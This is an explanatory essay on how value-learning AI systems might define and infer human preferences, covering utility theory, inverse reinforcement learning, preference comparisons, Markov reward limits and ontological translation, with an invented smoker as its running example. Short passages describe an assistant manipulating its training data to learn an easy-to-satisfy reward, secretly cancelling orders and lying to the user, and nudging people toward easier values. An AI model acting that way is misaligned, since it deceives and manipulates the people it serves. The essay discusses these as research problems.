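# Defining human values for value learners: what a value-learning agent needs from a formal account of human preferences

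## What a value learner does and why it needs a definition of values

A value learner is an AI system that infers what to pursue from evidence about human values and then acts on it. The evidence can be what people do, what they say, or which of two options they pick when asked to choose. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) explains why having designers write down the goal themselves looks unpromising for a very capable system. A machine whose only goal is to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments, because nothing in the goal rules this out. If designers forbid each bad method as they think of it, the machine will search for the nearest one they haven't forbidden. Soares compares the task to recognising cats in video. Nobody can write a rule for what a cat looks like, but engineers can train a recogniser on labelled examples, and perhaps they could train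 a system to recognise good outcomes in a similar way.

Labels for pictures of cats are easy to obtain because people agree on which pictures contain cats. The correct label is much less obvious when the question is what a person values. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) reviewed the proposals available at the time and argued that none gave a satisfactory definition of human values, which Sotala considered a serious shortcoming in any plan to build a machine that learns them.

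An invented case shows the difficulty. Mara smoked on 22 of the last 30 evenings, but every morning she says she wants to stop. The software assistant that does her shopping has to decide whether to order cigarettes this week. Knowing that smoking is bad for her doesn't settle the question, because the assistant is trying to find out what Mara wants, not what is good for her. Perhaps she wants to smoke, and says otherwise out of guilt or habit. Perhaps she wants to stop, and the cigarettes are lapses. She may also want both at once, like the addict in Sotala's *Desiderata for a model of human values*, who desires a drug and also desires not to desire it. Or what she wants may change overnight. The assistant can record every cigarette and every remark and still not know which explanation is true.

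### Utility functions, reward functions and policies

Most work on value learning takes its account of what a person wants from decision theory, which centers on the utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Any numbers in the right order are enough to rank outcomes, but an agent that acts under uncertainty has to average the numbers, so the gaps between them matter too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example. An even gamble between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, which is higher than the 2.5 average of an even gamble between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. If the 5 is raised to 10, the order of the outcomes stays the same, but the second gamble now has the higher average, 5.

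John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 when numbers fit for averaging exist. Their theorem concerns a person's preferences over lotteries, meaning gambles with known probabilities over a finite set of outcomes, and it has four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two options, the person finds at least one to be as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
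- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it stays so when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with any third option C.

A person's preferences satisfy all four if and only if some utility function exists such that the person always ranks lotteries by expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. In the encyclopedia's example, someone choosing a holiday likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff has 5, Bangkok must have 4. Both sets of numbers represent the same preferences, because the theorem fixes utilities only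 up to scale and zero point, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperature.

Real people break these axioms in experiments. A more basic obstacle for Mara's assistant is that the theorem takes preferences as its input, so the assistant cannot use it to find out what they are. Some economists identify a preference with a disposition to choose, which means, more or less by definition, that Mara prefers smoking on most evenings. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treat a preference as a judgement about which option is better, which explains choices but is distinct from them. By that definition, Mara may not prefer smoking even on the evenings when she chooses it.

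Utility functions score outcomes. For behaviour that unfolds over time, researchers more often use a Markov decision process, a model with four parts: states (it is evening, the craving is strong, there is a pack in the kitchen), actions (smoke, go for a walk), transition probabilities and a reward function. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the present state and the action; "Markov" means that the earlier past makes no further difference. The reward function gives each step a number. The agent aims for a high total over time, often with later rewards counting for somewhat less. If a cigarette gives Mara a reward of 3 tonight and −1 on each of the next five days, it leaves her 2 worse off overall, though tonight's step looks good on its own. A policy is a rule for what to do in every state, such as "smoke whenever the craving is strong". Ordinary reinforcement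 learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that produces a high total.

### Dewey's value learner

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent that does not start with a single utility function. It keeps a pool of candidates, gives each one a probability in the light of the evidence, and takes the action with the highest average value across the pool:

value of action a = Σ P(U | evidence) × U(a)

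The sum runs over the candidates U, and U(a) is the expected utility of the action if U is correct. In Dewey's full version, each candidate scores an entire interaction history, which is everything the agent observes and does. Theorists still work on agents of this general kind. For example, in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extended AIXI, an idealised reinforcement learner, to a wider class of utility functions. They also asked how to score a history when some of the agent's hypotheses predict only the beginning of it.

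Mara's assistant considers only two candidates for what she values. Under Smoke, she wants her evening cigarette, and under Stop, she wants to be rid of the habit. The assistant has three possible orders, and it gives each candidate a probability of one half before looking at any evidence.

| Order | Value under Smoke | Value under Stop | Average at 50/50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The usual cigarettes | 10 | 0 | 5 |
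| Half the cigarettes, plus nicotine patches | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Patches only | 2 | 10 | 6 |

The assistant buys half the cigarettes and some patches, an order that neither candidate ranks first. It hedges because it is unsure of its goal. This is an attractive feature of the design, since an agent certain of the wrong goal would not hedge.

The theorem does not determine how a unit of value under one candidate compares with a unit under the other, so someone has to decide this before the assistant can average. Each candidate's numbers have an arbitrary scale. Doubling every number under Stop, for example, changes no preference that Stop describes, but the averages become 5, 9.5 and 11, and the patches-only option ranks highest.

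The larger gap is in the term P(U | evidence). Suppose the assistant now sees Mara smoke in the evening and hears her say the next morning that she wants to stop. To apply Bayes' rule, it must multiply the odds between the candidates for U by the ratio of the probabilities of this evidence under each candidate. It therefore needs those probabilities, which two designers could specify quite differently.

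A designer who trusts behaviour assumes that people mostly do what they want, and that smokers talk about quitting whether they mean it or not. She gives the evening cigarette a probability of 0.9 under Smoke and 0.3 under Stop, and makes the morning remark equally likely under both. The odds move to 3 to 1 for Smoke, a probability of 75 per cent. The usual cigarettes then score 7.5, the half order 6.75 and patches 4, so the assistant buys the usual cigarettes.

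A designer who trusts considered statements assumes that a craving would lead to the cigarette in either case, while a remark after a night's sleep reflects what Mara wants. He therefore makes the cigarette equally likely under both candidates, and gives the remark a probability of 0.2 under Smoke and 0.8 under Stop. The odds move to 4 to 1 in favor of Stop. The "patches only" option now scores 8.4, against 6.2 and 2 for the other two, so no cigarettes arrive.

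Both assistants started with the same pool and even odds, watched the same day, and applied the same formula correctly. More data widens their disagreement. After ten such days, treated as independent evidence, the behaviour-trusting assistant holds odds of 59,049 to 1 for Smoke, and the other holds odds of more than a million to 1 for Stop.

Dewey acknowledged this dependence. He wrote in his abstract that agents could learn any utility function provided that their designers gave them "an idea of what constitutes evidence about that utility function". Sotala called the proposal a reasonable starting point but a very general one, with no criterion by which the designers or the AI could judge whether a candidate utility function is correct. Soares sketched a more advanced system that builds a model of its operator and then applies "explicit rules" for extracting the operator's preferences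 from the model, but he did not specify those rules. A definition of values would supply what both proposals lack. It has to state what makes Smoke or Stop true of Mara before anyone can argue about how probable a cigarette is if Stop is true.

### Learning from behaviour and from comparisons

Working methods rely on an assumption about how people choose. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for the reward function behind it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), defined the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, and found that a large set of reward functions fits any given policy. An encyclopedia entry, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, requires only nearly optimal behaviour. It gives the practical motive that engineers find it hard to write down how to trade one aim against another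 in a task such as driving.

Nobody behaves optimally all the time, so researchers commonly assume that people choose better actions more often, with random error. The Boltzmann formula makes this precise:

P(a in state s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, b))

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in state s, the sum runs over every available action b, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. When β is 0, every action is equally likely, and when β is large, the person almost never errs. Suppose smoking tonight is worth 3 to Mara, not smoking is worth 2, and β is 1. The probability that she smokes is exp(3) / (exp(3) + exp(2)) = 20.1 / 27.5, or about 0.73. If β were 5, it would be above 0.99.

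A learner does the calculation in reverse, inferring values from choices. Mara smoked on 22 of 30 evenings, which is also about 0.73. A learner that assumes β = 1 and treats the evenings as alike therefore infers that smoking is worth about 1 more to her than not smoking.

The other common source of evidence is direct comparison. Christiano and colleagues, in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which was better. People could also mark the two as equally good, or say that they could not compare them, and in that last case the researchers left the pair out of the data. To turn the answers into a reward function they used the Bradley–Terry model, which Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as the canonical basis for training reward models. Each item i has a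 hidden strength p(i), and the chance that a judge prefers i to j is p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)). Writing each strength as exp(r(i)) gives

P(i preferred to j) = exp(r(i)) / (exp(r(i)) + exp(r(j)))

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options with β set to 1, applied to the items being compared. The predictions depend only on the difference between the two scores, as with the Elo ratings of two chess players, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change them. Fitting the model means choosing the scores that make the recorded answers as probable as possible.

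Suppose a researcher asks Mara on ten mornings whether she would rather have an evening with a cigarette or one without, and she picks the one without nine times. The odds are 9 to 1, so a learner fitted to these answers scores the evening without a cigarette higher by the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. The learner that watched her evenings scored smoking higher by about 1, and both learners fitted their own data correctly.

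### The definition and the algorithm

A value-learning algorithm turns evidence into an estimate. A definition of values states what is being estimated, and so what would make the estimate right or wrong. The two are easy to confuse in the formulas above because each formula already assumes a definition. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025), which trains agents from comparisons, fits what it describes as "the human's internal reward function". The fitting procedure assumes that this function exists and that it produces people's answers with a particular kind of noise. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) more cautiously presents the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation to a complex feedback process, and the trained reward model as a proxy. It recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons held back from training, its calibration and the behaviour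 it leads to, and advises against reading its raw score as an absolute utility.

Accuracy on held-back comparisons is a good test of the algorithm. But such a test would not show whether Mara's assistant should act on the scores fitted to her mornings or the reward function fitted to her evenings, because data from further mornings would support the scores and data from further evenings would support the reward function.

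A definition can also exist without a usable algorithm. Sotala discusses a 2015 proposal by Sezener that equates a person's values with the program in them that generates rewards. The learner searches all possible programs for the one that best accounts for the person's actions, initially treating simpler programs as more probable. No computer can carry out that search exactly, though approximations might be possible. The proposal still specifies what the learner is looking for, so a critic can ask whether Mara has a single such program, and whether its output is what she means in the morning when she says she wants to stop.

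## What a usable definition must supply

Before proposing a definition of his own, Sotala listed the properties that any definition of a person's values should have. He published the list in a 2015 blog post and revised it for his 2016 paper, which has eight criteria in two groups. The first four bear on whether a model of human values is correct:

- Psychological realism: the model must fit what researchers know about human values and, at the least, must not mispredict what most typical test subjects do. A learner with a false picture of people is unlikely to get their values right.
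- Individual variation: it must represent people as different as Western and non-Western, or autistic and non-autistic. Psychologists often study averages, but a value learner should take everyone's values into account.
- Testability: it must be specific enough to give clear predictions, because engineers can't build anything from a vague model.
- Fit with existing theories: if neuroscience or moral psychology has established something about values that the model can't accommodate, the model is probably missing something important.

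The other four concern its usefulness to a value learner:

- Coverage of varied values: it must have room for abstract values such as a wish for autonomy, whose fulfilment may depend on details of one person's mind. The reason is again that everyone's values count.
- Internal conflict and higher-order desires: people endorse contradictory values in different situations and struggle to act as they would like. The model should represent these conflicts and the way people resolve them.
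- Change: it should predict how a person's values would shift after a given event. An AI could then warn people about choices they will regret, and would be less likely to go on enforcing values that they have since given up.
- New cases: technology and social change force people to reconsider how their values apply, as when the aeroplane raised the question of who controls the air above a landowner's field.

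The printed paper breaks off mid-sentence where it should explain the reason for the criterion on conflict, but Sotala gives an example earlier. In a test called "Less Is More", a child sees one tray with five treats and another with two, points to one, and receives the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point to the tray with five even though they understand the rule. A learner that assumed their choices reflected their preferences would conclude that they want fewer treats.

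The first item on the 2015 list was usefulness for AI safety engineering. Sotala considered it the most important item and the others arguably special cases of it. In the paper, it became the theme of the second group. He also added individual variation and coverage of varied values, and dropped the requirement that the model be "functional", meaning that it explain how values drive behaviour in enough detail for researchers to simulate agents with such values. Testability only partly replaces this requirement, because a model could predict Mara's evenings very well without explaining how her wish to stop affects them.

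Sotala already had a theory in mind that he thought could meet every criterion, so he was not neutral when he wrote the list. He also said he was far from certain that the list was complete.

### What the learner's formula takes in

Sotala's criteria describe a good theory of values. An engineer building Mara's assistant has the narrower task of working out what has to go into a formula like Dewey's before it can produce a decision. The seven requirements below rearrange Sotala's criteria around that formula and add some that he left out.

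1. A domain, meaning the things that each candidate scores. These could be single cigarettes, whole evenings or the course of Mara's life.
2. A scale, which settles whether the scores give only an order or also sizes that the learner can trade off.
3. A link from evidence to candidates, which gives the probability of a choice or remark if a particular candidate is correct.
4. A rule for conflicts and gaps, for when Mara's evening and morning rankings disagree or she has no view at all.
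5. A rule for change, which settles whose wishes count if Mara wants something different next year.
6. A rule for new cases, so that the learner can score options that Mara has never faced.
7. A target that the learner cannot shift to suit itself, for example by making Mara easier to please.

The strength of a preference matters even where no gamble is involved. A Future of Life Institute article on Sotala's work, which the institute funded, describes a driver who will pay a five-dollar toll to save five minutes but may refuse to pay ten. Another driver always takes the shortest route, whatever it costs. If both prefer to save time and to save money, a learner given only those preferences cannot distinguish between them.

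Data alone cannot provide the link from evidence to candidates. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) cites Armstrong and Mindermann's result that a learner can infer nothing about a person's reward function without some assumption about how the person is irrational. Charlie Steiner, commenting on Sotala's post, suggested that a learner will need a model of human behaviour anyway and might discover the structure of values for itself. But Steiner noted that designers would then have to specify which parts of the model are the person's values, which is much the same problem.

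For new cases, de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, proposes inferring values from other values. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because a scorpion threatens health and other things that people care about. Statistics about other people can predict someone's taste in music, but they give no guidance on events without precedent. A more powerful AI can bring about more such events. His formula for the value of an outcome o is

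V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Here r(o) is what o is worth to the person in itself. Impact(o, x) is how much o changes the expected value of a further outcome x, according to the person's own beliefs. Suppose Mara believes a new nicotine spray would raise her chance of quitting from 0.2 to 0.5. Quitting is worth 10 more to her than not quitting, and her dislike of the taste counts as −1. The spray is then worth −1 + 0.3 × 10 = 2 to her, and the assistant can work this out without having seen her choose one. An ordinary utility function could list a score for the spray and a score for quitting, but it can't record that she values the spray because it might help her quit.

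This method extends values that the learner already has right. It doesn't help with the 10, the number Mara would set differently in the evening and in the morning. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what an AI should do for someone who values smoking only because they falsely believe it is nearly harmless.

The last demand arises because a value learner already has values of some kind while it is learning. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) points out that these values affect how willingly the agent accepts new ones and how likely it is to manipulate the learning process. Everitt and colleagues describe one form of manipulation, in which the agent influences its training data so that it learns a reward function that is easy to satisfy. Delivering cigarettes is easier than helping Mara quit, so if the assistant's success depends on satisfying whatever values it attributes to her,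 it does better by asking for her views only in the evening. Everitt and colleagues review research finding that cross-checking the data between several sources greatly reduces this incentive.

Neither of Sotala's lists has a criterion against this. In the 2016 paper, Sotala would forbid an AI to rewrite a person's mind unless the person, given their existing values, would approve. But he also suggested that, where a person's values could develop in several directions, the AI might nudge the person towards the values that are easiest to fulfil, on the same condition. The protection therefore depends on how accurately the AI has learned the person's existing values.

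### Scoring Sezener's proposal

Sezener's *Inferring Human Values for Safe AGI Design* (2015) proposes equating a person's values with the program that generates their rewards. According to Sotala, it models a human as a reward mechanism and a decision mechanism, each of which can be any program.

The learner's preference for simpler programs comes from Solomonoff's universal prior, which roughly halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Suppose one program rewards every cigarette Mara smokes, and another, ten bits longer, also subtracts some reward when she smokes after resolving to stop. The longer program starts with about 1/1,024 of the shorter one's weight. It ends up with more weight only if it makes her recorded actions over about 1,024 times as probable as the shorter program does.

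Sotala scored this proposal against both of his lists.

| Criterion | 2015 post | 2016 paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Useful for safety engineering | Yes, if correct and if it can be approximated | Not a separate criterion |
| Psychologically realistic | A single reward process looks too simple, though it could stand for the combined output of several | Allows a range of models, some more realistic than others |
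| Individual variation | Not on the list | Compatible with a vast range |
| Testable | Too general | Too general to make new predictions |
| Functional | Arguably not; the reward function is a black box | Not on the list |
| Fits existing theories | Possible, but not done | Possible, but not done |
| Covers varied values | Not on the list | Any computable value, though simplicity alone may not favour the plausible ones |
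| Internal conflict | Seems to exclude it | Seems to exclude it, though the right agent model might represent it |
| Change | Seems to treat the reward function as fixed | Possible in principle, but the learner still has to find the right function |
| New cases | No obvious way | No obvious way, unless the estimated function happens to generalise as a human would |

The proposal does best on coverage, which is whether some program could represent a given value. It allows any program, so the answer is nearly always yes. But allowing any program also makes the proposal untestable, since almost any behaviour fits some pair of programs. Good coverage is therefore weak evidence that the learner would find Mara's values.

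Sotala judged the same proposal more favourably on value change in his second scoring because he read it differently. In 2015 he took it to be a search for one unchanging function. A year later he noted that a single function can give different rewards for the same observation at different times. A program could reward Mara's cigarettes until 1 March and penalise them afterwards. But before March that program predicts the same rewards as a shorter one without the date, so the prior favours the shorter one. The proposal can therefore represent a change of values, but it gives the learner no way to anticipate one, which Sotala's criterion also requires.

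Rewards may also be the wrong thing to look for. In the forum discussion *Human preferences as RL critic values*, one participant argues that their reward circuitry by itself would rate heroin highly, although they avoid heroin and do not value it. The conference poster *AI Alignment and Human Reward* describes a person's reward function as an innate disposition to treat stimuli as valuable for the purpose of learning, and calls for precision about which values an AI is supposed to learn. Nicotine may well be rewarding to Mara in this sense, and she isn't denying that when she says in the morning that she wants to stop.

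### Values as a taxonomy

*A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) starts from social psychology instead of rewards. It represents a value as a taxonomy, with a general word such as "fairness" at the top, more specific ideas below it, and properties that a computer can check at the bottom. The taxonomy is a directed acyclic graph (a network of one-way links with no loops) plus a function that assigns importance to its nodes, for instance from −1 for strong opposition to 1 for strong support. *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (Klingefjord, 2024) objects that bare words like "freedom" don't specify how or when they apply, and the taxonomy's bottom layer addresses this objection.

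The running example is uHelp, an app for finding help with daily tasks. A community of single mothers understood fairness as balanced give and take, because they wanted to avoid members who ask for help and never offer it. A community supporting older people found this definition unsuitable, since the older members mostly ask for help. It took fairness to mean an even division of work among the volunteers.

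Osman and d'Inverno score behaviour by multiplying each property's importance by the degree to which the behaviour satisfies it, then averaging the results. If one property has importance 1 and is half satisfied, and another has importance 0.5 and is satisfied to degree 0.9, the score is (0.5 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.475.

The scores are reliable only if the properties are defined correctly. Osman and d'Inverno explain balanced give and take as not asking for more help than one volunteers, but their printed formula requires the ratio of requests to offers to be greater than 1. This is presumably a slip, but a machine using the formula would give its highest scores to members who ask for more help than they offer.

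The taxonomy specifies what is being scored, and on what scale, much more definitely than Sezener's proposal does. People can also read and dispute it, unlike a long reward program. Its weak point is how it gets importances from evidence. They come either from what people state, which takes a lot of effort, or from separate learning methods, which are prone to error by the paper's own account. Handling a new context means adding nodes and resetting importances, so the taxonomy records how a community has extended its idea of fairness but doesn't predict the extension.

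Conflicting values are a problem here too. If Mara has two properties, "smoked tonight" and "went without a cigarette tonight", each with importance 0.8, then every evening satisfies exactly one of them and scores 0.4. The taxonomy contains both of her values but can't guide the shopping. If the importance of smoking were raised to 0.9, evenings when she smokes would score 0.45 and the others 0.4, but the framework gives no reason for choosing 0.9.

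### When an accurate account gives no single ranking

Osman and d'Inverno require importance to be coherent within a taxonomy, meaning that a parent node's importance must be an average of its children's. They accept that people are not always coherent, and think AI systems can help them be more so. Sotala started from a psychological theory that locates values in the feelings attached to a person's concepts, and acknowledged that such values need not yield a consistent ranking. He suggested that the learner could predict how the person would reason their way out of a contradiction, but noted that the result might depend on which dilemma the person considered first.

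Forcing a single consistent ranking on Mara makes the description of her less accurate for both evenings and mornings. The learner that watched her evenings scored smoking about 1 higher than not smoking, and the learner that questioned her in the mornings scored it about 2.2 lower. Both assumed the same amount of random error, so suppose their scores share a scale. The average is then −0.6. With β = 1, the Boltzmann formula predicts from this average that she smokes on about 35 per cent of evenings, but she smoked on 73 per cent. It also predicts that she picks the evening with a cigarette in about 35 per cent of the morning comparisons, but she picked it in 10 per cent.

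Keeping two sets of scores, one for evenings and one for mornings, predicts Mara's choices far better. But the assistant places one order a week, and it can't decide what to buy from two conflicting rankings. A designer could use the double model for prediction and a separate, consistent ranking for decisions. Further observation of Mara would test the double model but not the separate ranking, which depends on a normative assumption, a premise about what counts as her preference or her mistake that observation alone cannot supply. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* gives the example of a person who likes bacon but wishes to stay slim. It relies on such assumptions even to establish that the person has both values, before weighing them against each other.

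## What human values are defined over

The designers of a value learner must first decide what it will assign scores to. The simplest candidate is a world state, a full description of how things stand at one moment, but scoring states ignores how they came about. Suppose Mara gets through a month without smoking, either because she resisted every craving or because her assistant secretly cancelled her orders and told her that the shop had run out. If both months leave the world in the same state, a utility function over states must score them equally, even though Mara would be proud of having resisted and angry about the trick if she knew of it.

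Scoring whole histories, as Dewey's full version does, removes this problem. Armstrong gives "don't speak ill of the dead" as an example of a preference that needs a history. The dead person may have left no trace in the present state, so the rule has to refer to the past. Armstrong also wants the domain to include states of the person who holds the values, such as being satisfied with life or being an honourable friend. The domain can't consist only of such states, though, because if only Mara's satisfaction counted, convincing her that she had quit would score as well as helping her to quit.

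Histories are hard to work with because there are so many of them. With one yes-or-no choice each evening, a month of 30 evenings has 2³⁰ possible histories, more than a billion, and no learner will gather evidence about each one. Reward functions avoid this problem by scoring single steps and adding up the scores.

### What a reward on single steps cannot express

Suppose Mara allows herself exactly one cigarette a day, either at lunch or in the evening, because two are too many and she is miserable with none. The learner's model has two states, lunch and evening, and in each she can smoke or abstain. At lunch, smoking earns a reward of a and abstaining earns b. In the evening, smoking earns c and abstaining earns d.

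| Plan | Total reward | Acceptable to Mara? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smoke at lunch only | a + d | Yes |
| Smoke in the evening only | b + c | Yes |
| Smoke both times | a + c | No |
| Never smoke | b + d | No |

The totals of the two acceptable plans add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the totals of the two unacceptable ones, so no choice of numbers can rank both acceptable plans above both unacceptable ones. Discounting the evening doesn't help, because it shrinks c and d in the same proportion.

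The example adapts one from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, by Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021). They considered three things a designer might want to convey to an agent: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. They proved that each type includes cases that cannot be expressed by a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step. "Always move the same direction" on a grid is another such case, because it permits four policies and no Markov reward ranks those four above all the rest. To see how common the problem is, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every environment, Markov rewards could not express some of the sets, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies were less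 alike.

One of their counterexamples is less troubling. It requires a reward to distinguish between two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) interprets a preference between policies as a preference between the outcomes they eventually produce, and on that reading nobody can prefer one policy to another if the two always behave identically. This doesn't rule out Mara's rule, because her four plans produce visibly different days.

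A designer who knows the rule can repair the model by adding "has she smoked today?" to the evening state, so the limit depends on how the model describes the world. Abel and colleagues provide an efficient algorithm that detects when no suitable reward exists, but it takes the acceptable policies as input, and a value learner doesn't know those yet. Suppose Mara has her cigarette at lunch on half of all days and in the evening on the rest. A learner using the Boltzmann formula with the original two states sees her smoke half the time in each and infers that she is indifferent between smoking and not smoking in both. It then predicts two cigarettes on a quarter of days and none on another quarter, and it rates those days as highly as the one-cigarette days she actually chooses.

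Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, found that the problem extends to three broad classes of preference. One class combines several objectives. If Mara judges a plan by either her health or her peace of mind, whichever is worse, her best next step depends on how much of each she has already had. A single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several rewards only if a weighted sum of those rewards would rank the policies the same way.

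Attitudes to risk are also hard to capture with a reward function. Someone may prefer a reliable total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, which averages 5.5. Decision theorists would model this with a second utility function that rises more slowly at high values. Skalse and Abate proved that a Markov reward can't replace that second function. If two reward functions rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, their totals differ only in scale and zero point.

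Their third class, which they call modal, concerns what an agent could do. Their example is the instruction that an agent should always be *able* to return to its starting state, whether or not it ever goes back. Mara might not mind smoking tonight as long as she could stop if she chose to. She could smoke the same cigarettes in two histories but have been able to stop in only one of them, so even a complete record of events may leave out something she cares about. A designer can construct a reward that gives the right ranking in any one environment, but only by working out every state from which she could still stop. No single reward gives the right ranking in every environment, unless the preference didn't depend on what was possible.

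These results assume that the reward has to rank all policies correctly. If it only has to make one given policy optimal, and that policy always takes the same action in the same state, a suitable Markov reward always exists. Skalse and Abate defend the stricter standard by arguing that training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of imperfect ones matters. They also point out that specialised algorithms can already handle some of the preferences that Markov rewards can't express. But most value-learning methods, including the one Christiano and colleagues used with video clips, fit a single Markov reward whether or not the person's preferences have that form.

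### Things that exist in a person's model of the world

A richer reward format still needs a list of things to score. Mara and her assistant can agree about what a cigarette is, but agreeing about what a friendship is would be harder. The assistant's model might contain messages, visits and small loans between Mara and an old friend, but nothing that corresponds to the friendship itself. An assistant that maximised messages would miss what she values.

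Wentworth named this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He imagines a person who has a causal model of the world and a utility function and who reasons perfectly, so that none of the difficulty comes from human error. Most of the variables in such a model are latent, meaning that the person infers them from evidence rather than observing them directly. Even a tree is latent, since only light from it reaches the eye. The person's utility function takes these latent variables as its inputs.

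The person also wants the variables to actually have good values, not just good estimated values. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. He ranks a world low if he notices mass graves in its news broadcasts, so the AI may learn that he prefers genocides to go unreported. Asking him to rank the AI's actions instead would work only if he could predict their effects and his world model could represent the actions at all. A premodern thinker's world model, for example, might have had no place for genetic engineering.

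An AI that tries to help such a person can use the person's model of the world or its own. If it uses the person's model, it inherits that model's false predictions. If it uses its own, the variables that the person cares about may not appear in it. In Wentworth's extreme case, a person values the happiness of ghosts, and there may be nothing in the world for the AI to improve. He thinks some other concepts do correspond to something in the world. Trees, for example, form a recurring pattern that helps anyone predict things, and an alien with a very different picture of the world could still discover it. The pointers problem is to determine which variables in a person's model correspond to something outside the model, what they correspond to, and what "correspond" means.

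### Translating a goal into a new model

A learner can face the same problem with its own goal when it replaces its model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent with a classical model of physics and the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature. The goal refers to the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, it has to work out what its goal now requires.

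The agent could avoid this crisis if its goal referred only to what its sensors receive, since the possible inputs stay the same whatever model it uses. AIXI works this way. De Blanc rejects the solution because designers care about changes in the world, and a signal that stands in for those changes is something the agent might manipulate. He proposes a translation instead:

1. Take the old model, with a utility for each of its states, and the new model. Both have finitely many states and share the same actions and sensor readings.
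2. Look for a map φ that assigns to each new state a probability distribution over old states, together with a second map that goes back the other way.
3. Test the maps by prediction. Translate a new state into the old model, predict there what an action will do, translate the result back, and compare it with the new model's own prediction. Do the same in the opposite direction, and for sensor readings.
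4. Choose the maps with the smallest total mismatch, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they diverge.
5. Give each new state the average utility of the old states to which φ assigns it, weighted by their probabilities.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. A simple search, run ten times from random starting points, found several solutions. In the best one, the ends of the new corridor map to the ends of the old one, the second cell maps to the old second cell, the fourth maps to the old third, and the middle cell is split almost equally between those two old cells. The right-hand end therefore gets utility 1 and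 every other cell gets 0, as one would hope.

The right-hand end is an easy goal to carry over because the agent can identify it in both models. If the goal had been to stand in the old second cell, the same map would give the new second cell a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5. The 0.5 reflects a resemblance between the models, but whether the middle cell is half as good depends on why anyone wanted the agent in the second cell, and neither model contains that reason. De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models.

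In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), Demski doubts that even the best available translation is the right target. His example is depression, which people often treat as one hidden condition that causes many symptoms. Many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another, with no single condition behind them. An AI that modelled every link between these problems might have no variable for depression, but people would still want their depression gone. Convincing them they were cured would not help, and adopting their simpler model would waste the AI's knowledge. If no good translation exists, Demski wants the AI to recognise this rather than act on the least bad one.

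He suggests that people's own standards should decide what counts as keeping track of the thing they value. A patient can trust an expert's judgement of depression over their own without sharing the expert's theory, and could come to trust an AI for similar reasons. This doesn't settle cases in which people don't trust themselves. Demski describes a community whose morality centres on keeping the ghosts of its ancestors happy. If its members learned that ghosts don't exist, they could keep their honesty and diligence but drop the explanation, abandon everything the ghosts had justified, or try to work out which values they would have come to hold anyway. A record of their present values might predict which they would do first, but they might not want an AI to treat that first reaction as their considered view.

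### Extending a value through the reasons for it

Reasons can matter even when every concept still applies. American law traditionally gave landowners control of everything above their land, to "an indefinite extent, upwards". After aeroplanes arrived, Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1946. Justice Douglas argued that otherwise every transcontinental flight would expose its operator to countless trespass suits.

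Sotala uses the change in airspace law to argue against models that treat a preference as a black box. Land and the air above it still existed after the aeroplane was invented, so a translation like de Blanc's could have carried the old rule over intact. The rule needed changing because it now obstructed air travel. Sotala suggests that the revision seemed right because it hardly weakened the landowners' position and made a new kind of travel possible. He offers this as an intuition, without evidence of what Congress intended. But a learner that had recorded only "ownership extends upwards without limit" would have had no way to consider the revision.

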